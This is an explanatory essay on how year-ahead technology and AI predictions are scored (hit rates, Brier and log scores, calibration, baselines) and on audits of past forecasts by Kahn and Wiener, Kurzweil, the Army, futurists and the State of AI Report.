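# How accurate year-ahead technology predictions have been, and what improves AI forecasts

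## What a technology forecast is and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will do, what it will cost, how many people will buy it or when it will come out. Companies, analysts, journalists and researchers publish forecasts every year, many of them for the next twelve months. These year-ahead forecasts should be the easiest to check, because their outcomes are known so soon. It should therefore be possible to find out how accurate they have been, whether forecasters really do expect too much of consumer devices and too little of artificial intelligence (AI), and which methods improve on the usual guesswork.

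To score a prediction, a grader needs a deadline, a threshold that separates yes from no, and ideally a probability. Most published predictions lack at least one of these. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (2013) examined 32 hours of Australian political television and found only 20 forecasts that could have turned out false. The researchers judged 13 of those correct, but this 65% hit rate covers very little of what the pundits said, because most of them had qualified their predictions too heavily to be wrong.

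Some old technology forecasts are also too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to grade, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" is hard to grade because it is unclear how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Another forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer qualifies.

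People can interpret words for probability differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took that to mean a higher chance. Such words also make forecasts hard to score, because if a forecaster writes "likely" and the event does not happen, nobody can say how wrong the forecaster was.

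### Turning a prediction into a question

Take "Waymo will expand to London", a prediction about a company that runs driverless taxis. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the question form of it as an example of bad wording. Waymo might be said to "expand" when it announces the plan, when a regulator lets it run tests or when the first customer pays for a ride, and months could separate these events. A gradable version, written in December 2025, might run as follows:

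> Before 1 January 2027, will Waymo carry a fare-paying member of the public on a public road in Greater London with nobody in the driver's seat? Rides by employees and free trials do not count. The answer will be based on an announcement by Waymo or the British transport regulator, or on reports in two national newspapers if neither makes one. A later suspension of the service does not change the answer.

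A forecaster can assign a prediction a probability, such as 35%. Resolution, the decision about what the outcome was, then follows rules that everybody could read beforehand.

*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, advises question writers to define their terms, name a source that should still exist at the deadline, and provide a fallback in case it doesn't. It also recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which checks whether someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because seeing the future perfectly would not settle what counts as a goal. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower, testable ones.

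Even careful people write questions that turn out to be hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms didn't specify what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to step in. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. In the paper's own sample of 100 machine-written questions, a human checker annulled three, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection.

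### The scores

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of graded predictions that came true:

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{\text{predictions that came true}}{\text{predictions graded}}$$

It suits flat statements ("X will happen") and ignores confidence. The other measures need probabilities. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ questions, the Brier score is the average squared gap:

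$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Several forecasting tournaments did the same. Their scores are twice as large as those from the formula above, so scores from different studies can't always be compared directly.

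The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Confident errors lower it sharply. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that forecasting 99.9% instead of 99% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

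Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose forecasters earned the probability they had put on the right answer. For the question "will this die show a six?", a forecaster would earn 0.72 on average by honestly answering 17%, but 0.80 by falsely answering 5%. With the log score, the honest answer scores higher on average, at −0.45 against −0.54.

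Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things that a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen. To measure it, a grader sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ forecasts with an average probability of $\bar p_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of its events happened, then

$$\text{Calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k - \bar o_k)^2$$

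Forecasts of quantities, such as next year's shipments of headsets, often come as a prediction interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of true values $y_i$ that land inside:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } l_i \le y_i \le u_i}{N}$$

If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, the intervals are too narrow. A scorer should check width as well as coverage, because anyone can reach 100% coverage with intervals from zero to infinity.

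### Why good calibration is not enough

In a hypothetical example, four people forecast the same ten events, seven of which happen. The first person gives every event a 70% chance, the second gives every event 50%, and the third gives every event 100%. The fourth gives 90% to the seven events that happen and 10% to the three that do not.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
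|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 100% for all ten | 0.09 | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

The forecaster who says 70% throughout is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which events will happen. The one who tells the seven from the three is slightly *mis*calibrated (events called 90% likely happened every time) and is far more useful. A standard breakdown of the Brier score shows where the difference comes from. With $\bar o$ for the overall share of events that happened, and equal probabilities within each bin,

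$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2 + \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The middle term measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Meteorologists call it "resolution", but forecasting websites use that word for settling a question. It is 0.21 for the forecaster who tells the events apart and zero for the other three. The last term depends only on the events, and here it is 0.21 for all four forecasters.

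*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show that a better-informed forecast can have worse calibration. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five candidates given 10% won, a rate of 20%. The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the informed forecaster only slightly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

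A forecaster who knows only how often a type of event happens, its base rate $b$, has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A score of 0.05 could therefore come from a very skilled forecaster answering hard questions or from someone who knows only the base rate answering easy ones, so comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is mostly meaningless. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) partly corrects for this with an adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty.

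### Baselines

Hit rates also depend on how difficult the forecasts are. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. Within two months of publication, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

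Finley did have some skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, while random guessing would have got about two right. The hit rate made him look excellent but didn't show this skill.

The same is true of technology predictions, because most of the striking things that could happen in a given year do not. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so someone who answered No to all of them would have a hit rate of around 70%. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, acknowledges that "nothing unusual happens" would score well as a forecast but tell readers nothing. Without a baseline, the report's own strict hit rate of 48% is therefore not evidence of either good or poor forecasting.

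A baseline forecast is a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat. For quantities, two rules cover most cases. The no-change baseline sets next year's value equal to this year's, $\hat y_{t+1} = y_t$. The trend baseline repeats the latest change, either by the same amount, $\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + (y_t - y_{t-1})$, or by the same proportion, $\hat y_{t+1} = y_t \cdot (y_t / y_{t-1})$. If a device sold 8 million units last year and 10 million this year, the no-change forecast is 10 million, and the trend forecasts are 12 million and 12.5 million. If sales then reach 12 million, an analyst who predicted 13 million was close but less accurate than both trend forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the usual baselines are 50%, the base rate, or always predicting No.

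A skill score expresses the comparison in one number:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier score of the baseline}}$$

NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, recommends this form because raw Brier scores depend so much on the sample. In the ten-event example, with the base rate as the benchmark, the person who separates the events has a skill of 0.95, the one who says 70% has zero, and the one who says 50% has −0.19. That base rate is hard to beat because nobody could have known beforehand that seven of the ten events would happen. Brier made the same point about rain and advised forecasters without better information to use past frequencies.

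Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the baseline used for comparison. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on events in simulated worlds. On questions with mid-range probabilities, 23 models beat a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17 beat the base rate. On rare events, 16 beat the base rate, but none beat a constant forecast of 5%.

### What can spoil a track record

Even with the right formula, the score depends on which predictions are graded. Muehlhauser noticed that writers support their view of long-range forecasting with a few examples, choosing prescient forecasts if they think it works and embarrassing ones if they think it hopeless. A fair audit has to fix its sample before anyone looks at the outcomes. Grading too early also biases the sample. If someone grades "by 2030" predictions in 2026, the ones that have come true count as hits and the others stay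 open, so there are almost no misses. Paleka and colleagues found this effect in question sets that researchers use to test AI forecasters. In at least 3.8% of one set and at least 10% of another, the answer followed from the fact that the question had already resolved.

Self-grading is a serious problem, though less so if the grader publishes each prediction's original wording and a reason for each verdict. Much of the grader's latitude comes from the category "partly right". The State of AI Report's score rises from 48% to 57% when it gives half credit for partial hits, which the report itself advises readers to treat with suspicion. Vague wording adds to the latitude, because a friendly grader can choose the interpretation that came true.

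Luck also affects a forecaster's score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten independent events will see exactly seven of them happen only 27% of the time. Distinguishing a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 60% of the time takes about 180 independent questions (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), which is eighteen years of predictions at ten a year.

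And the questions are rarely independent. One unexpectedly strong AI model can settle a dozen predictions about test scores, revenue and rivals' releases at a stroke. If every pair among $n$ outcomes has correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 questions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is between eight and nine. Metaculus gives less weight to closely related questions in its tournaments for this reason. Correlation also rewards gamblers. As Paleka and colleagues explain, a contestant who treats one big uncertain event as settled, such as a presidential election, and answers everything else to match will often fail badly. But that contestant has a better chance of finishing first than an honest one, so the top of a leaderboard tends to overstate skill.

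### Direction, timing and size

Hit rates and Brier scores also don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so they can't test the claim that people overestimate gadgets and underestimate AI. To test it, an auditor has to average the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) and check whether the result is zero.

A forecast can be wrong about direction, size or timing. Suppose a device sold 10 million units this year and an analyst predicts 15 million for next year. If sales fall to 9 million, the analyst got the direction wrong. If they rise to 12 million, the analyst got the direction right but the size wrong. If they reach 15 million two years late, the analyst got the timing wrong. A yes-or-no question on whether sales will reach 15 million next year resolves No in all three cases.

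The State of AI Report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It recorded a miss a year later, and the prediction came true after that. Scoring this as a failure is right, because the deadline was one year. But a prediction that comes true late is quite different evidence about whether forecasters expect too much of AI than one that never comes true. In other misses, the report foresaw the trend but named the wrong company.

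### Superforecasters

Many studies of AI forecasting compare domain experts with "superforecasters". The word comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how their team took the top 2% of its forecasters after the first year, 60 people, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been luck. On forecasts made in the first week of a question, their average Brier score that year was 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups, although working alongside other strong forecasters probably accounts for some of that gap. The team had selected them using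 geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date, which stayed open for 102 days on average. The results therefore show skill at geopolitical questions over a few months, but not how well that skill carries over to technology forecasts a year ahead.

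## Studies of decades of published technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of one hundred innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list is useful for testing forecast accuracy because it is long, has a deadline and was not chosen with hindsight. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds grade every item on a five-point scale. The top two grades, "Bingo" and "Okay", were for innovations that had materialised, and "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" were for those that had not. About 45 of the hundred passed, meaning their average grade was "Okay" or better. The panel gave its highest grades to cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and multiple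 applications of lasers. It graded human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

It is hard to say whether 45% is good because there is no baseline. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same hundred items.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. The economist John Kay, who had looked at the same forecasts a few years earlier, argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected past progress forward in 1966 would have expected far too much of materials, transport and medicines, and too little of electronics.

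These two findings are consistent. A forecast that businesses will use computers everywhere by 2000 comes true whether it happens in 1999 or in 1980. When a field moves faster than forecasters expect, most forecasts of this form come true, so a high hit rate can result from underestimating the pace of progress. Albright's 80% therefore doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener understood computing better than medicine.

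### Military forecasts, and the effect of horizon

The most favourable audit is by Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, they searched publications from the 1990s for statements about ground warfare in 2020 and extracted 81 from five sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then made 637 assessments of these statements and could give partial credit. Overall accuracy was about 76%, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical things such as weapons and vehicles.

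The grading rule was generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if a system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the developed world. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. The 76% therefore reflects whether the technologies existed, regardless of whether anyone had adopted them. Under this rule, six of the eight experts who graded "a tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned" gave it full marks.

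Shannon Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Each forecast in their database predicted the year of an event and counted as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A twenty-year forecast could be off by up to six years, and a one-year forecast by less than four months. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones.

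Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from technologies that arrived early. One that appeared ten years earlier than forecast counts as a miss under Fye's rule but a hit under the Army's. Forecasts one to five years ahead did about as well as those six to ten years ahead, but the allowed margin grows with the horizon, so equal success rates mean that timing errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. With a fixed margin of, say, one year, the shorter forecasts would have done better.

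Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. However, experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point, which suggests that expert judgment is better for predicting *whether* something will happen and trend fitting is better for predicting *when*. Across technologies in general, events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later, so the forecasts were not consistently optimistic. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012) and again found that quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rates.

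Almost all of these audits cover only events that forecasters expected, so they can't show whether the forecasters could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Kott and Perconti describe a small exception. In 1981, researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine that forecasters expected to occur within thirty years and nine that they did not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of foresight, and it covers only one field at a very long range.

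### Ray Kurzweil's predictions under different graders

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. So many people have graded them that we can see how much the scores depend on the grader.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) grades 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counts 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong, and adds the first two groups to get 86%. "Essentially correct" means that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He argues that he made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair defence of his view of the future, but it does not help anyone who needs to know what will exist in a given year. In an earlier tally, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's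 *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he divided the book these came from into 108 predictions.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, mostly through internet forums, who made 531 assessments on a scale from "true" to "false". The instructions allowed Kurzweil two extra years and full credit for trivial predictions, but no benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the statements separately using nearly the same instructions.

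Dan Luu, a programmer, was the strictest grader. In a 2022 essay reviewing the records of well-known futurists, Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86% figure. Luu read each prediction as written and counted it as correct only if every part was true.

| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier tally | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
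| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171, for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59, for 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of assessments and include "weakly true" ratings. Stricter grading explains only part of the drop from 86% to 7%, because Luu's list is a different set that includes many predictions for 2019, which turned out worse. In Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 assessors made 3,078 assessments and judged more than half of the predictions strongly wrong.

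Kurzweil and Luu both grade Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 that "Cables are disappearing" and that components "such as pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers" would communicate using short-distance wireless technology. Kurzweil marks it correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading and he had never said that cables would be gone. In a trial grading of his own, Armstrong rated it "weakly true" because wireless components had become more common, although the office around him was full of cables. Luu marks it wrong and adds that cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

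Kurzweil has a better case here than Luu allows. His list for 2019 says that cables "have almost completely disappeared", so his prediction for 2009 must have meant something weaker. But the second sentence of the 2009 prediction is quite definite, and nearly all computer displays still had a cable that year. The verdict depends on which sentence a grader treats as the prediction. The weaker version was also very likely to come true, even as seen from 1999.

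Other disagreements follow the same pattern. Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes from rings and pins up to thin books, and graded the prediction "essentially correct". Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictation. He conceded that they did not, but still graded the prediction "partially correct".

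A forecaster's hit rate depends partly on how assessors divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer in *Assessing Kurzweil* treated this as two predictions, marking the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, for a hit rate of 50%.

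Kurzweil is not the only futurist to grade himself generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports grading his own forecasts for 2025 as 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct". Outside graders all gave Kurzweil far lower scores than these, which is a reason for caution about the yearly lists of predictions that forecasters grade themselves.

### Whether futurists' record is fine

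Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that nobody can foresee such things, so he examined how accurate old forecasts had been. His *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) rests mainly on an audit he commissioned from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy. Arb collected about a third of the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, extracted the predictions and graded them for accuracy and difficulty. Among predictions at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

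Karnofsky calls the three writers collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and was impressed that some of Asimov's correct predictions were detailed and not obvious at the time. He rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". The three writers made their predictions casually, so he expects people who weigh evidence and debate their estimates to do better.

Luu reads much the same evidence as a record of failure. The futurists with enough concrete predictions to score got between 3% and 10% right, and Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly overstates forecasters' accuracy. Arb graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky's percentages leave out the third group. If 30 of 100 predictions were clearly right, 30 clearly wrong, 20 ambiguous and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method would give 50%. Luu drops the ambiguous ones but counts near misses as wrong, which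 would give 38%. Luu also objects that Arb credited some statements that could not have been false, including one that something "may well" happen.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about the 2019 Kurzweil data, and Luu's own calculation has problems. Karnofsky took 12% of the predictions to be true, a figure that comes from adding up all the votes. Luu calls this meaningless because assessors could skip questions, and instead averages the votes for each prediction, which leaves three of 105 (3%) that round to "true". But 24 of the 34 assessors answered every question, so skipping can't have distorted the total much. Averaging also lets a few dissenting votes change the result. If 29 of 34 people call a prediction true and five call it false, it no longer rounds to "true". By the same method, only 32 predictions round to "false", and the other 70 are neither. Luu has a stronger complaint about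 the 2009 data, where each statement received only about three assessments from Armstrong's volunteers. Luu also suggests that the volunteers picked the statements they liked, but they worked through randomly ordered lists.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about what a prediction is for. Karnofsky wants to know whether thoughtful people can foresee anything about the distant future, so a bold prediction that comes roughly true impresses him, and getting half of the hard questions right is enough for his argument. Luu asks whether readers could have relied on the predictions as written, and they could not. Luu also thinks Kurzweil deserves little credit for boldness, since his correct predictions were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

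Luu is right that the published claims were unreliable. Neither Luu nor Karnofsky can establish whether the futurists did better than an informed guesser would have, because nobody recorded what informed guessers expected. Karnofsky admits that his rating of how difficult the predictions were is a judgement call.

Language models may reduce the work of grading forecasts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract and grade the technology predictions in one article by Asimov. Ten of the extracted predictions matched ones Arb had graded, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb's graders. The model can apply a grading rule to many more texts, but a person still has to decide whether a near miss counts as wrong.

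### What applies to forecasts one year ahead

None of these audits isolates forecasts for the next twelve months. The closest is the group in Fye's database that looked one to five years ahead. Kurzweil's predictions probably give the cleanest comparison of horizons, because he made both the ten-year and twenty-year sets in the same book. The ten-year set did clearly better. The best-scoring technologist in Luu's audit, the software engineer Steve Yegge, got about half of nine predictions right, mostly over five to ten years. The shorter horizon may not explain his score, because Luu chose him from memory as someone with a good record, and Yegge knew the industry well.

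Forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields in three separate audits (Albright's, the Army's and Fye's). Kurzweil wrote mainly about computing, yet most outside graders scored him poorly. One explanation is that he was better at predicting what computers would be able to do than how people would use them. Luu concedes that Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 was technically true, but refuses to score it because the measure is so crude. By contrast, Kurzweil's predictions about dictation, paperless reading and computer displays in glasses could come true only if millions of people changed their habits.

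Other futurists made similar mistakes. Patrick Dixon foresaw the falling price of telephone lines and concluded that homes would have many of them. Kay notes that automated grocery shops, from the 1967 list, were feasible but that people did not want them. These examples seem to fit the claim that forecasters expect too much of consumer devices and too little of the underlying technology, but they do not test it.

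Albright concludes that forecasters should look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs lead to more uses, which lead to further progress. Fye's results support this, but a trend helps only if the forecaster measures it honestly. According to Luu, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. The actual American figure was about 0.2 years. Backtests of technology costs are a much better check on trend lines than examples chosen by a futurist.

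### Why calibration cannot be measured

Hardly any of these forecasters gave probabilities, so a 45% hit rate could reflect reasonable guesses or overconfidence. Auditors have sometimes removed the few indications of confidence that the forecasts did contain. Kott and Perconti rewrote statements that a technology was possible "if sufficient progress is made" as predictions that it would be available. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident the three writers had been. Spicer considers a Brier score inappropriate for such texts.

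Kahn and Wiener come closest to an exception. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of their hundred estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which implies chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the original hundred above 83%. If so, they expected at least 83 to come true and were hugely overconfident. But this depends on how one reads those two remarks, and Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict "any particular aspect" of the future.

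## Yearly prediction lists graded by their own authors

Some organisations publish technology predictions every year and grade them about twelve months later. These lists have the one-year horizon that audits of older forecasts lack, but the forecasters themselves decide which predictions came true. The State of AI Report has the most open grading. It comes from Nathan Benaich and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, which invests in AI companies.

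Each edition ends with up to ten predictions, and the next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

The choice matters most for the October 2025 list, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. It scores 20% strictly and 45% with half credit. The earlier lists together had a strict rate of 53%, and only eight of their 59 predictions were partials. One reason for the change may be that some of the 2025 predictions joined two conditions, as Benaich (2025) points out in *State of AI Report 2025*. One required both that a major retailer make over 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents and that advertising spending on AI agents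 reach $5 billion. If two independent conditions each have a 60% chance, both come true 36% of the time and at least one does 84% of the time. Joining conditions therefore makes hits rarer and gives a grader more chances to award a partial.

### Results by topic

The report's breakdown by topic covers the lists from 2018 to 2024. It leaves out two predictions that had categories of their own.

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | Total graded | Score with half credit |
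|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 63% |
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 75% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 67% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| Biology, safety and media (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |

The report concludes that its predictions about technology and the companies building it are more accurate than its predictions about dealmakers and governments. That is plausible, but there are too few predictions to show it. Three hits out of eight are compatible with a true hit rate from 9% to 76% (a 95% confidence interval). If industry and hardware predictions were equally likely to come true, chance would produce a gap in hits at least this large about a third of the time. The scores also depend on how predictions are labelled. A failed prediction about investment in humanoid robots counts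 under "industry", and moving it to "investment" would raise the industry score to 83% and lower the investment score to 30%.

All eight hardware predictions are about chips and the companies that make them, so their weak score doesn't test the claim that forecasters expect too much of consumer devices. The four misses were predictions that there would be a wave of mergers involving AI chip start-ups, that a prominent start-up would close or be sold cheaply, that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion, and that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. Testing the claim about consumer devices would take other evidence, such as a comparison of sales forecasts with shipments.

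### Why predictions missed

The report considers timing the main problem with its predictions, and its reasons for eight of its 23 misses include the word "yet". In October 2024 it marked its prediction of a billion-dollar training run as a miss and suggested that readers "give it another year". It now describes that prediction as "overtaken by events", but names no model and gives no cost. It has better support for its 2018 prediction about Asian chip companies, which it marked as a miss in 2019, because chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

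Some late predictions were far off at the deadline. ASML was then worth about $165 billion, a third of the predicted $500 billion, and according to the report it took years longer to approach that value. Any prediction that has not come true can be called early, so a fair test would set a second deadline and count how many misses had come true by then. The report gives examples but no such count.

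Other predictions identified a trend but named the wrong company. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that Apple's strong research results would speed up the move to personal AI that runs on people's own devices. According to its *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, the momentum came from small models that anyone can download and from new chips across the industry. Apple's rebuilt assistant was delayed until 2026, and the company agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power it. The report had treated good research papers as a sign that a good product would follow. *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* also acknowledges that the prediction combined two forecasts, one about what would happen and a harder one about who would make it happen. Its claim that the first was right is difficult to check, because the prediction set no threshold for "momentum".

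The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would "trail off" as companies struggled to find customers, but funding rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier, but funding would have grown even without that deal. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes the growth to investors' willingness to pay for the chance that AI would make general-purpose robots possible, long before there was evidence of demand. The prediction about funding was wrong, though the report's doubts about demand may still prove correct.

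This was unusual, because nearly all the other misses were predicted events that did not happen. A list of expected events can hardly produce any other kind of miss, so this pattern doesn't show that the report's authors are too optimistic about AI. Developments that nobody thought to list don't affect the score. For example, the October 2022 list came out weeks before ChatGPT and contains no prediction about chatbots.

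### Whether an outsider would agree with the verdicts

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* prints every prediction with its verdict and a short reason, so readers can check the grading. Many of the verdicts are easy to accept. For example, the report predicted in 2019 that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the highest figure it found was Waymo's 1.45 million.

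Some of the grading looks generous. One prediction was that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model counted as a hit scored 89.53%, against the best model's 90.88%, with about a fifth as many parameters, so it met neither condition. Another prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of America's Billboard chart or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The stated reason for the hit is that one song "already did this" and another reached number 27 in Germany. A third prediction, that a large AI company would buy a chip company, became a hit after the report broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds", despite a promise never to edit the original wording. Counting these three as misses would lower the strict hit rate from 48% to 43%.

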